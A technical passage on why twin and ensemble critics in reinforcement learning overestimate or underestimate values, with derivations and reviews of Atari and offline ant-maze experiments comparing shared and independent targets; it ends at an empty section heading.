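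**Neighboring actions have related errors.** A neural network that overrates one torque will usually overrate a slightly stronger one too, so a continuous range of torques doesn't contain infinitely many independent chances for an error. Statisticians have studied this version of the problem because brain researchers look for places where several scans all exceed a threshold. *On the Probability of Conjunctions of Stationary Gaussian Processes* (Dębicki, Hashorva and colleagues, 2013) describes how the probability of such an overlap behaves at high thresholds. Pham later derived an explicit formula for smooth, independent error curves, in which the probability depends on the length of the range and on how steeply the errors rise and fall.

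Suppose the slope of each error curve has a standard deviation of σ per hundredth of the torque range. Pham's formula then implies that, on average, one stretch of torques has an error above 2.36σ with one critic, or above 1.39σ with the minimum of two. These levels are close to those for 100 separate actions, and smoother errors correspond to fewer actions. For correlated curves, Pham proved only an upper bound, but Zhou and Xiao's results for rougher correlated curves contain the same factor, exp(−t²/(1 + ρ)), as the result for a single pair of errors. Correlation between errors at neighboring torques changes the effective number of actions but not how the level grows with ρ.

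That number can still be huge when an action has many dimensions. If each of a humanoid's 21 action dimensions had just two settings far enough apart for their errors to be unrelated, there would be 2²¹ combinations, or about two million.

**Real errors may have heavier tails than Gaussian errors.** If the two critics' errors are Gaussian with any correlation below 1, the probability that the second exceeds a given level when the first does falls toward zero as the level rises. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, this probability approaches a positive limit at every correlation above −1, according to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*.

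With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of zero, the limit is 0.08. Searching N actions against two such critics is like searching about N/13 against one, a much smaller reduction than from N to √N. With a million actions, the level is about 29σ for one critic and 15σ for the minimum, compared with 4.75σ and 3.09σ for Gaussian errors. Taking the minimum still halves the error, but the remaining error is very large. Zero correlation doesn't mean independence here, because an action that is extreme for one critic is more likely to be extreme for the other. A correlation measured over ordinary actions may therefore be a poor guide to how the critics' errors are related for the actions that an extensive search would find.

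In online learning, new experience corrects errors that both critics share. The system eventually tries the overrated torque, the pendulum falls, and the low rewards enter the replay buffer. Training on them lowers both critics' estimates, and the actor then has to find another overrated action. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) points out that in offline learning, the policy can drift towards actions missing from the dataset whose estimates are too high, and no feedback from the environment corrects them.

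Learning also violates the assumption that each action is drawn independently. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to candidates chosen using earlier scores, but only if, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's averaged error still has a mean of zero and the same limit on its spread. An actor that keeps moving towards a region where it has found high estimates can violate this condition, because the errors there may be positive on average. Their guarantee also does not cover training in which the policy and its evaluators keep changing in response to each other, as an actor and its critics do.

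## How shared data and shared targets make critics err together

The calculations so far took the error correlation ρ as given, but it depends on how the critics learn. Shared data and shared targets both raise it, in different ways.

### A shared target closes the gap in a table

Suppose each critic stores its values in a table and moves towards the same target y with step size α:

Q₁ ← Q₁ + α(y − Q₁) and Q₂ ← Q₂ + α(y − Q₂).

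Subtracting one update from the other removes y:

Q₁ − Q₂ ← (1 − α)(Q₁ − Q₂).

Each update toward a shared target multiplies the gap between two Q-tables' estimates for the updated state-action pair by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. Fujimoto and colleagues' convergence proof uses this step to show that the two tables become identical. With α = 0.1, about 0.5% of the gap remains after 50 updates, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

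The gap between the two estimates closes just as quickly when the target is wrong. If the true value is 100 but the target stays at 130, estimates of 110 and 104 become 129.90 and 129.87 after 50 updates. The minimum is then only 0.03 below the higher estimate, and both are almost 30 too high. Chen uses the same shrinking gap to argue that Decorrelated Double Q-learning converges. That method trains the critics to differ, but the argument leaves the decorrelation term out of the update.

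With independent targets, the gap closes much more slowly because each critic's target includes that critic's own estimate of the next state's value. If the pendulum stays upright in the same state and the actor repeats the same torque, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.999 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. About 95% of the gap remains after 50 updates, and shrinking it to 0.5% of its original size takes about 5,300 updates.

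Shared data can cause a shared error even when the targets are independent. Say gusts of wind make the pendulum fall half the time after a certain torque, but it stayed up in three of the four trials in the replay buffer. The average recorded reward is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so both critics learn a reward that is 0.25 too high.

### Starting weights keep neural critics apart away from the data

A neural network does not store a separate value for each action. Training pins down its estimates at the recorded state-action pairs, and the network fills in the rest. For extremely wide networks, there is a formula for how it does this, which Ghasemipour and colleagues use in their analysis of critic ensembles. After training on fixed targets until the fit is exact, the estimate at any state and action is

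Q(s, a) = Q⁰(s, a) + w · (Y − Q⁰(X)).

Here Q⁰ is the untrained network's output, X is the list of recorded state-action pairs and Y is the list of their targets. The list w gives, for each recorded pair, how much the estimate at (s, a) changes when that pair's target rises by 1. These numbers come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends on the architecture but not on the starting weights, so twin critics have the same w.

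Rearranging the formula separates what the critics share from what they don't:

Q(s, a) = w · Y + [Q⁰(s, a) − w · Q⁰(X)].

With a shared target, the first term is the same for both critics. Only the term in brackets differs, and it depends on the starting weights. It is zero at the recorded pairs, where both critics match their targets.

For example, suppose the buffer contains a gentle torque with a correct target of 100 but no strong torque, whose true value is 60. If w is 0.8, the critics might develop as follows.

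| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle torque before training | 2 | −1 |
| Strong torque before training | 5 | −3 |
| Gentle torque after training | 100 | 100 |
| Strong torque after training | 83.4 | 77.8 |
| Error for the strong torque | +23.4 | +17.8 |

Both estimates for the strong torque include 0.8 × 100 = 80 from the shared extrapolation, which is 20 too high. The starting weights add 3.4 to one estimate and subtract 2.2 from the other. Taking the minimum therefore removes part of the error from the starting weights but none of the error from extrapolation. If the gentle torque's target rose by 30, both estimates would rise by 24 and the gap between them would still be 5.6.

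Real networks have finite width, so their kernels differ somewhat and change during training. Even so, there is evidence that starting weights matter a lot. *Shared Learning* (2017) reports that in Bootstrapped DQN, which puts several value estimators on top of one network, independent starting weights mattered more than training the estimators on different samples.

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble members give similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where data are scarce. This is the usual reason for treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but the sign can be weak. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) tested a policy that learned to choose the actions an ensemble disagreed about least. If disagreement were a perfect guide to uncertainty,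 the policy would have imitated the dataset. Disagreement among ten critics was a better guide than disagreement among four, and the paper leaves open whether a larger ensemble would be good enough.

Beeson and Montana (2023), in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*, found that critics disagreed relatively little about actions outside the dataset when the policy was free to choose any action, so a very low minimum required a large ensemble. Training the policy to stay closer to the recorded actions made the critics disagree more, whether their targets were shared or independent.

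### Errors passed back along a chain

A shared target also carries errors from one state to the state before it. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that when a critic doesn't fit its targets exactly, the remaining errors add up, with discounting, over all later steps. For a simple chain of states, we can calculate how taking the minimum changes this sum. These results are new calculations, not measurements.

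Let m′ be the error of the minimum in the next state. Each critic inherits γm′ through the shared target and adds a fresh error of its own, u₁ or u₂, because it fits the target imperfectly:

e₁ = γm′ + u₁ and e₂ = γm′ + u₂.

The inherited part is a shared error, so it passes through the minimum unchanged:

m = γm′ + min(u₁, u₂).

Suppose the fresh errors u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then min(u₁, u₂) averages −0.56σ. The next table shows the errors going backwards from a final state that inherits no error, with γ = 0.99.

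| Number of later states | Error correlation ρ | Average error of each critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.56σ |
| 10 | 0.86 | −5.3σ |
| 100 | 0.97 | −35σ |
| No limit | 0.97 | −56σ |

Far from the end of the chain, the two critics make almost the same errors, and both greatly underestimate the true value. With σ = 0.5 and a true value of 100, their estimates would average about 72. At γ = 0.9, the correlation between their errors settles at 0.74 and the average error at −5.1σ.

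This is consistent with the earlier result that highly correlated errors leave the minimum little to subtract. The minimum still subtracts only 0.56σ in each state, but the deductions add up because each one enters the target for the state before and becomes part of the error that both critics share. The critics' total errors may therefore be highly correlated even when the minimum has had a substantial effect during training, because they contain the same long series of deductions.

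With independent targets, each critic inherits only its own errors, so the two critics' errors stay uncorrelated and average zero. Their standard deviation grows to 7.1σ, and taking the minimum once at the end lowers the estimate by 4.0σ on average. In this chain, the shared target makes the critics far more alike and about 14 times as pessimistic.

The correlation of 0.97 requires fresh errors in different states to be independent. The average of −56σ holds without that assumption, because averages add even when the errors are correlated.

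An experiment on a simulated bus line supports the idea that repeated deductions can build up a large underestimate. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, trained ten critics to help decide how long buses should wait at stops when passenger arrivals and travel speeds are random. When the shared target used the minimum of the ten, the estimates were 673 too low on average. When it used the mean, they were 16 too high, and the system earned more reward. The actor trained on the minimum in both versions, so the change came from the targets. The estimates were more accurate with the mean in all three training runs, but three runs of each version is a small sample, and taking the minimum of ten critics subtracts more than taking the minimum of two.

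### When the accumulated error becomes positive

The chain has a negative average error because its fresh errors are independent and average zero. If they instead have a correlation κ and a common average b, the error of the minimum far from the end averages

(b − σ√((1 − κ)/π)) / (1 − γ).

The numerator is the earlier formula for the minimum of two correlated errors, applied only to the fresh errors. The sign changes when b exceeds σ√((1 − κ)/π). The table gives the long-run average in units of σ for γ = 0.99.

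| Correlation of fresh errors κ | b = 0 | b = 0.1σ | b = 0.3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −56 | −46 | −26 |
| 0.5 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −18 | −8 | +12 |
| 0.99 | −6 | +4 | +24 |
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +30 |

κ matters much more here than the correlation between the total errors. At κ = 0.99, an average fresh error of 0.06σ cancels the deduction, and any excess accumulates as overestimation.

An actor can create such a positive bias by choosing actions with high estimates. Suppose the actor picks from several equally good torques in every state. They all lead to the same next state and so inherit the same error, but each has its own independent fresh errors. The next table shows the long-run average error of the value used in the target, in units of σ for γ = 0.99.

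| Number of torques | One critic | Two critics, actor searches the minimum | Two critics, actor searches Q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −56 | −56 |
| 2 | +56 | −10 | −28 |
| 3 | +85 | +13 | −18 |
| 5 | +116 | +38 | −10 |

If the actor maximizes the minimum of the two critics, as in SAC, three equally good torques are enough to turn the underestimate into an overestimate. If it maximizes Q₁, as in TD3, the average stays negative because Q₂'s fresh error didn't influence the choice. But with five torques, a correlation of only about 0.1 between the critics' fresh errors brings the average to zero, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about +43σ.

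Like Thrun and Schwartz's worst case, these figures assume equally good actions in every state. If one torque is clearly best in every state, the result is again −56σ. The sign of the accumulated error can depend on fairly small changes in the task and in how the critics fit their targets, so we can't tell from theory alone whether trained twin critics will overestimate or underestimate.

### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

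In the chain, lowering the target for one state always lowers the estimates for earlier states. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network. For example, a straight line fitted through the values y₁ at torque 1 and y₂ at torque 2 gives an estimate of 2y₂ − y₁ at torque 3, so lowering y₁ by 1 raises that estimate by 1.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved a theorem about what this can do to an ensemble with a pessimistic target. They consider critics that all evaluate the same fixed policy from the same fixed dataset and differ only in their starting weights. Training goes in rounds. In each round, the system computes the targets and then fits every critic to them. Afterwards it reports a cautious estimate, namely the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. The theorem compares two kinds of target:

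- **Independent targets:** each critic uses the reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state.
- **Shared targets:** every critic uses the reward plus γ times the ensemble's cautious estimate for the next state.

The matrix C describes how the networks extrapolate. Each row corresponds to a next state in the dataset, paired with the action the policy would take there, and each column corresponds to a recorded state-action pair. An entry is the change in the estimate for the row's pair when the target for the column's pair rises by 1, so each row is a list w like the one above. Entries can be negative, as in the straight-line example.

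Let δ be the part of a critic's estimates for the next-state pairs that its starting weights leave behind, which is the term in brackets from before. Repeated rounds of training multiply effects by

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

As the number of rounds grows, the cautious estimate approaches the ensemble's ordinary, unpenalized average minus one of these penalties:

- independent targets: √E[(Bδ)²]
- shared targets: B√E[δ²]

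The squares and square roots apply to each entry separately, and E is the average over starting weights. The theorem assumes that γ times the size of C is below 1, since training may otherwise diverge.

The only difference is the order of the operations. With independent targets, the chain of updates acts on each critic's leftover δ first, and the penalty is the spread of the results. That spread is a square root, so it can't be negative. With shared targets, the spread is taken first and the updates then act on it. The spreads are never negative, but B can contain negative numbers, so the penalty can be negative, in which case subtracting it raises the estimate.

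A small made-up case shows how. Take two next-state pairs with γ = 0.5 and spreads of 1 and 3. The only non-zero entry in C is −0.8, in row 1 and column 2. Since C² is then zero, B is just 1 + γC, and the shared penalty for the first pair is

1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) × 3 = −0.2.

Pessimism about the second pair lowers the second target by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because of the negative entry, this raises the estimate for the first pair by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The first pair's own penalty is only 1, so its cautious estimate is 0.2 above the ordinary average. With independent targets, the penalty for the first pair would be about 1.6 if the two leftovers are uncorrelated, and between 0.2 and 2.2 whatever their correlation.

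If the entry were +0.8, the shared penalty would be 2.2, at least as large as the independent one. The shared penalty is at least as large whenever C has no negative entries, because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. This explains why the shared target was so pessimistic in the chain, where each error passes back with a positive weight. Sharing can make the penalty too large or negative, depending on how the networks extrapolate.

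"Optimistic" here means higher than the ensemble's unpenalized average, but not necessarily higher than the true value, which does not appear in the theorem.

### How often the bonus appears

To check that such cases arise without careful construction, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a simulation with linear critics, for which the equations have the same form. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, and each dataset contained five episodes of five steps. They drew the states, actions and rewards at random and set γ to 0.5. In each next state, the evaluated policy repeated the action that the data recorded for the previous state.

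They repeated this with 1,000 random seeds and discarded the runs in which training could diverge. In 221 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one of the 25 next-state pairs. The problem can therefore occur without a contrived dataset, but this count is a poor guide to how often it would affect a robot. A single pair is enough for a run to count, the data have none of the regular structure of real movement, and with only 25 examples in 60 dimensions, the critics have to extrapolate almost everywhere.

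Shared targets caused no visible problem in another experiment by Ghasemipour and colleagues. A policy moved right along a line whose middle third had no data, with a discount of 0.99. Estimates for states to the left of the gap should be uncertain, because the policy has to cross it, while estimates to the right should be fairly certain. An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets showed this pattern. Shared targets, using either the minimum or a cautious estimate, appeared to approximate the independent ensemble's lower bound well. Ghasemipour and colleagues still call shared targets "fundamentally ill-formed", because a penalty for uncertainty should never be able to become a bonus. That is a fair objection to relying on shared targets as a guarantee, even if the bonus is rare in practice.

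### From the theorem to twin critics

The theorem concerns the mean minus the standard deviation over all possible starting weights, whereas TD3 and SAC use the minimum of two critics. A calculation that is not in the paper connects the two. With a shared target, the critics' estimates for the next-state pairs differ only in their leftovers δ₁ and δ₂, so taking the minimum leaves the rest unchanged. In very wide networks the leftovers are Gaussian with mean zero, and their minimum averages −1/√π times their standard deviation. The average penalty from the minimum is therefore 0.56 times the theorem's shared penalty, with the same sign. In the made-up case, the minimum would add an average bonus of 0.11.

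This extension keeps the theorem's other assumptions, two of which are far from normal practice. One is that the policy stays fixed. In practice, training pushes the actor toward actions that the critics overrate, so the leftover errors at its chosen actions no longer average zero. The theorem does not account for this source of bias.

The other is infinite width, the limit the theorem describes, in which networks don't learn new features from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues repeated the experiment with the line at widths from 32 to 32,768 units. With the theorem's weight scaling, the ensemble's spread shrank as the networks grew, and the expected pattern of uncertainty faded. With a different scaling that lets wide networks keep learning features, even the widest networks showed the pattern. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that feature learning explains the difference, but call this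 a hypothesis. The formula may therefore poorly predict the size of the disagreement in practical networks, even if the mechanism behind the bonus also exists there.

### Later replies

Later work has mostly adopted the recommendation to use independent targets without testing the theorem directly. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023), Wen, Yu and colleagues use independent targets for maze navigation, where such targets had done better in benchmark tests. But they attribute this to shared targets being too pessimistic there, so that the system avoids unfamiliar actions it needs to try. They consider shared targets adequate for simpler walking tasks. In some of their systems, Zhang and colleagues compromise by taking 75% of the value in each critic's target from its own estimate and 25% from the ensemble's minimum.

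*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) objects to using disagreement between critics to guide exploration, whether the critics share a target or have independent ones. Critics with a shared target all estimate the value of the same policy, so their disagreement gives no information about other policies. If the targets are independent, the critics estimate different policy-dependent quantities, and their disagreement reflects more than uncertainty about one common value. The paper instead proposes a critic that takes the policy as an input.

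Wen, Yu and colleagues blame a penalty that is too large, which is the opposite of the problem in the theorem, where the penalty becomes a bonus. Both are possible, since shared targets can produce excessive pessimism, as in the chain, or optimism, as with the matrix C. Either could lower a system's score, so telling them apart requires comparing the critics' estimates with actual returns.

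## Experiments that vary what the critics share

Removing one shared ingredient and leaving the rest of the system unchanged can show how much sharing it matters. Two sets of experiments do this in detail. One varies whether the critics share network weights and training data in online learning, and the other varies whether they share learning targets and network weights in offline learning. They measure how sharing changes overestimation or scores, but neither measures the error correlation ρ.

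### Two estimators for Atari games

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) studies neural networks that learn to play Atari games. These systems need no actor because there are only 18 possible actions, so a network can estimate the value of each one and pick the highest. Double DQN, the usual remedy for overestimation in this setting, trains one network and uses a slowly updated copy of it as the second estimator, so the two make similar errors.

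Deep Double Q-learning trains two estimators, Q₁ and Q₂. As in van Hasselt's original tabular method, the target for Q₁ uses Q₂'s estimate for the action with the highest Q₁ value, and vice versa. Each estimator is trained on its own random batches, but both sample from the same replay buffer.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, the estimators share every hidden layer and differ only in their output layers. In the second, they share the layers that process the screen image, and each has its own two layers after that. In the third, they are completely separate networks. The researchers trained each design and Double DQN on 57 games, with five runs per game.

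To measure overestimation, they let the trained system play, averaged its value estimates over all the actions it took, and subtracted the average return it achieved. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Crossing two estimators with shared hidden layers reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but usually didn't eliminate it. Estimates generally fell further as the estimators shared less. When the estimators shared only the image layers, or nothing, the estimates were often too low.

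Scores did not follow the same order. Nagarajan and colleagues scaled each score so that random play is 0 and human play is 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. By this measure, all three designs beat Double DQN, but separate networks gained the least. The table also gives final scores for three games.

| | Double DQN | Shared hidden layers | Shared image layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
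| Gain over Double DQN, all games | – | 31% | 32% | 23% |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,121 | 5,085 |
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |

Reducing how much the networks share greatly increased the score in Demon Attack but sharply reduced it in Venture. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation doesn't necessarily improve performance, because the changes that reduce it also affect how well the networks learn.

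### From overestimation to correlation

They also infer that separating the networks made the two estimators less correlated. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose all 18 actions are equally good, and the two estimators' errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, independent from one action to the next. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest of 18 errors, which averages 1.82σ. With crossing, Q₁ picks the action and Q₂ evaluates it, so the error averages 1.82ρσ. Crossing therefore removes a tenth of the overestimate at ρ = 0.9 and all of it at ρ = 0.

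But overestimation would also fall if ρ stayed the same and the errors became smaller. The measurements can't separate these explanations, because they average the two estimates. Errors of +5 and +5 have the same average as errors of +15 and −5.

Nor does underestimation imply a negative correlation, since Double Q-learning can underestimate even when the errors are independent.

### Separate data and identical starting weights

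Separate networks can still learn the same errors from the same stored games. On 11 of the games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each estimator its own replay buffer, half the normal size, and sent every new transition to one of the two at random. This substantially reduced the estimates in both designs. With shared hidden layers, the overestimation moved closer to zero, but the overall score was slightly lower than with one buffer. With separate networks, the estimates fell further and the scores dropped a lot.

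Besides changing the correlation, this test halves the number of different transitions each estimator learns from. Separate networks each have to generalize from their own half, while shared hidden layers still learn from both buffers. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the low scores.

The update rate is another possible confounder, because Deep Double Q-learning updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the growth of overestimation. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled Deep Double Q-learning's rate on the 11 games, its scores fell, but its estimates were still less inflated than Double DQN's. Halving Double DQN's rate hardly changed its score in three runs of each of the 57 games. The slower updates therefore don't explain the main results.

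In all three designs, the two estimators start with identical weights, so any difference between them must come from training on different batches. With separate networks and more frequent updates of the target networks, different starting weights lowered scores in some games and made no difference in many others. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that two estimators that learn from each other are harder to train if they start far apart.

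### How far the Atari results apply to twin critics

In an appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues contrast their method with clipped double Q-learning, which trains both critics on the same batches and towards the same target, the minimum of the two critics' estimates at one policy's action. They point out that the tabular equivalent would give both estimators the same experience and the same target, an update that closes the gap between the two tables.

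Twin critics usually differ only in their starting weights, whereas the Atari estimators start out the same and drift apart because their data and targets differ. So the experiments show that shared weights and shared data can affect the bias of a crossed target, but not how much either would change the minimum in TD3 or SAC.

They do suggest that if separate data makes crossed targets too low, it could make clipped targets lower still, because the minimum is never higher than the crossed estimate for the same action and the same two estimates. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict their claims to discrete actions and say that extending the method to actor-critic systems is "not seamless".

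### Shared and independent targets in offline learning

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared three ways of setting the critics' targets. In their own method, each critic learns from an independent target. The method combines the critics' estimates only when training the actor, which maximizes the average estimate minus 4 or 8 times the standard deviation. In the two alternatives, every critic learns from the same target, based either on the lowest estimate (the shared minimum) or on the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation (the shared lower bound). The three versions differ by only two lines of code.

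The locomotion tests used three simulated robots with four datasets each. With four critics, the shared minimum did about as well as independent targets, but the shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's scores dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets, while independent targets did as well as before. An appendix that covers both ensemble sizes describes the shared minimum less favorably, as much worse than independent targets and only on par with a single critic.

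Accumulated pessimism could explain the drop. For independent Gaussian errors, the minimum of four critics averages 1.03 standard deviations below their mean, and the minimum of 64 about 2.3 below. In the chain of states from the previous section, with γ = 0.99, these biases would add up to −103σ and about −234σ, compared with −56σ for two critics. The chain is idealized, and the benchmark scores don't show whether the critics' estimates were that low.

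Large ensembles with a shared minimum can still do well. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes An and colleagues' version as often needing a large ensemble for stable performance. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, Wen, Yu and colleagues used ten critics with a shared minimum for locomotion and outscored five earlier methods on 11 of 12 datasets. Other features of their system may have helped, such as training the critics to give similar values for similar states.

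### The ant mazes

The larger difference appeared in tasks where a four-legged robot, the "ant", must walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner. It receives a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 everywhere else. The recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so the system has to combine parts of different runs into a route.

Both kinds of shared target failed completely here, with either 4 or 64 critics. Independent targets did better than Implicit Q-Learning, the strongest earlier method, which avoids evaluating actions that are missing from the data. The table gives normalized scores for the medium and large mazes, each with two datasets.

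| Maze and dataset | Implicit Q-Learning | Independent targets, 4 critics | Independent targets, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The versions with shared targets had only two training runs per setting, compared with five for independent targets, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a complete failure at both ensemble sizes. A more serious concern is that other details of the setup may affect results in these mazes. Conservative Q-Learning, another offline method, also failed completely in these experiments, although its developers had reported a score of 61.2 on the first dataset in the table. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce that score even with the published code.

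The paper presents the failure of shared targets as support for its theorem, but a low score is equally consistent with excessive pessimism. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the choice of target mattered in this system than of why it mattered.

### Ensembles that share parts of a network

Separate networks are expensive. With 64 of them, training ran at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper versions of their method:

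- **Multi-head ensembles** share everything except the last layer, and 64 critics ran at 88% of the speed of one.
- **Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensembles** share everything except the first and last layers, and ran at 61%.
- **Batch ensembles** share the main weights of every layer, but each critic rescales them with its own factors. They ran at 29%.

Batch ensembles did best of the three on the locomotion tasks. In the mazes, all three failed with most settings, whether they had 4 critics or 64. So neither independent targets with mostly shared weights nor separate networks with a shared target were enough.

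In the Atari games, by contrast, sharing layers gave better scores than using separate networks. One likely reason is that the offline actor depends on disagreement between the critics to detect unfamiliar actions, so it loses information if shared weights make them agree. Deep Double Q-learning doesn't use disagreement in this way, and its mistakes lead to new experience that can correct them. Neither study tested this explanation.

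Sharing weights can also work well offline if the task is easier. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses critics built much like batch ensembles, all trained towards a shared minimum. Its method averaged 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 71.2 for An and colleagues' method with ten separate critics. About three quarters of that gap comes from three datasets on which the ten-critic method's scores varied widely between runs. The two systems also train their actors differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights. The comparison did not include the mazes.

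### Later results with independent targets

Wen, Yu and colleagues come closest to replicating the maze result. They report that independent targets also did much better in their experiments, but they give no scores for the comparison. With ten critics and independent targets, their system scored between 61 and 92 on the medium and large mazes. They also suggest that independent targets make estimates for unfamiliar actions more varied, which may have contributed to unstable scores when the system later learned online.

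Ghasemipour and colleagues' scores are out of date as a benchmark. Their method had the best average in the mazes in early 2023, according to *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), but that paper introduced a method that measures unfamiliarity without an ensemble and gets results on par with ensembles. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported an average of 85.2 with 64 critics on the four datasets in the table above, compared with 80.6 for Ghasemipour and colleagues' 2022 method. The average rose with the number of critics, from 56.1 with one to 63.3 with two and 74.0 with four. This experiment varied the number of critics but not what they shared.

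Some recent methods still use shared targets. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics towards one pessimistic target on a newer set of tasks that includes ant mazes, and *GEM* (2026) also trains all its critics towards a single target. *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) gives each critic its own batches but uses a target that combines all the critics' estimates.

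Other recent experiments change the number of critics. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports similar final scores with two and four critics on two locomotion datasets. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two established methods did worse without their second critic on a large ant maze and one other task. This shows that a second critic can help in a maze, but not how much of the benefit depends on the two critics having different errors. Few studies test that dependence, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes missing tests of individual components as a common flaw in offline research.

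## How alike trained critics are, and how to measure it

In the Atari and offline experiments, researchers changed what critics share and then measured bias or scores. Others have compared the trained networks directly, by their outputs, hidden layers, the slopes of their estimates and the gaps between those estimates. These comparisons alone can't give the error correlation ρ, because two accurate critics would also look alike. Measuring ρ also requires knowing how much reward the actions actually earn.

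### Similar outputs

*Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (Yang and Nguyen, 2021) comes closest to reporting a correlation. Yang and Nguyen built a version of SAC for tasks that require memory, such as swinging up a pendulum without observing its speed. In the standard version, the actor and the two critics each had their own memory layers. In a version that used less computation, all three shared one set. Yang and Nguyen took ten episodes from the replay buffer and correlated the two critics' estimates. With shared layers, the correlation and the estimates were both higher, but the returns were similar.

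Yang and Nguyen reasonably suggest that such a high correlation could make the minimum ineffective, but the correlation between the critics' outputs is a poor guide to ρ, the correlation between their errors. Suppose the true values in the buffer have a standard deviation of 50, and each critic adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 that is unrelated to the true value. As ρ rises from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors), the correlation between outputs rises only from 0.99 to 1.

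### Similar hidden layers

*Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) examines the internal representations of the networks in Maxmin DQN, a relative of clipped double Q-learning for tasks with a small set of actions. Maxmin DQN takes the lowest of the networks' estimates for each action, and its target uses the action for which this minimum is highest. Each network trains on its own batches from a shared replay buffer.

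Neurons in two networks don't correspond one to one, so Sheikh and Bölöni used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inputs that each network treats as similar. Both networks receive the same n inputs, and the activations of a layer form a matrix with one row per input, X for one network and Y for the other. In the simplest version of CKA, K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of rows in X, and L = YYᵀ does the same for Y. The score is

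CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and multiplying by H subtracts averages. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same up to scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. For a layer with a single output, it equals the squared correlation, so a CKA of 0.96 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 or −0.98.

Swapping two neurons in one network doesn't change the score. This is useful for hidden layers, but it makes the score harder to interpret for the output layer, where each neuron gives the value of one action. Two networks would still score 1 if their outputs were identical except that one had the values of "left" and "right" swapped.

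Sheikh and Bölöni trained one agent with two networks for about 3,000 episodes of Catcher, a game of catching falling objects, and showed how similar the networks were at four checkpoints. The similarity was fairly low after 500 and 2,000 episodes, when returns were relatively high, and extremely high in every layer after 1,000 and 3,000 episodes, when returns were lowest.

This is an association in a single training run. If similarity and returns were unrelated, the two most similar checkpoints would still have the two lowest returns one time in six. Even if the link is real, poor play could be causing the similarity, since an agent that plays badly may keep seeing the same few situations, which might make its networks more alike. In another test, all networks started with identical layers. On Catcher and one other game, the unmodified algorithms did about as well as before, so similar starting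 weights alone did not noticeably lower returns in those two games.

The critics' output layers were more than 96% similar after training in almost all the standard setups, averaged over five runs. But high similarity can also mean that both networks learned their target well. In a preliminary demonstration, two networks of different sizes learned a sine wave with different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. Their outputs went from 0% to 98% similar, as expected of two networks that fit the same curve.

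### Similar slopes

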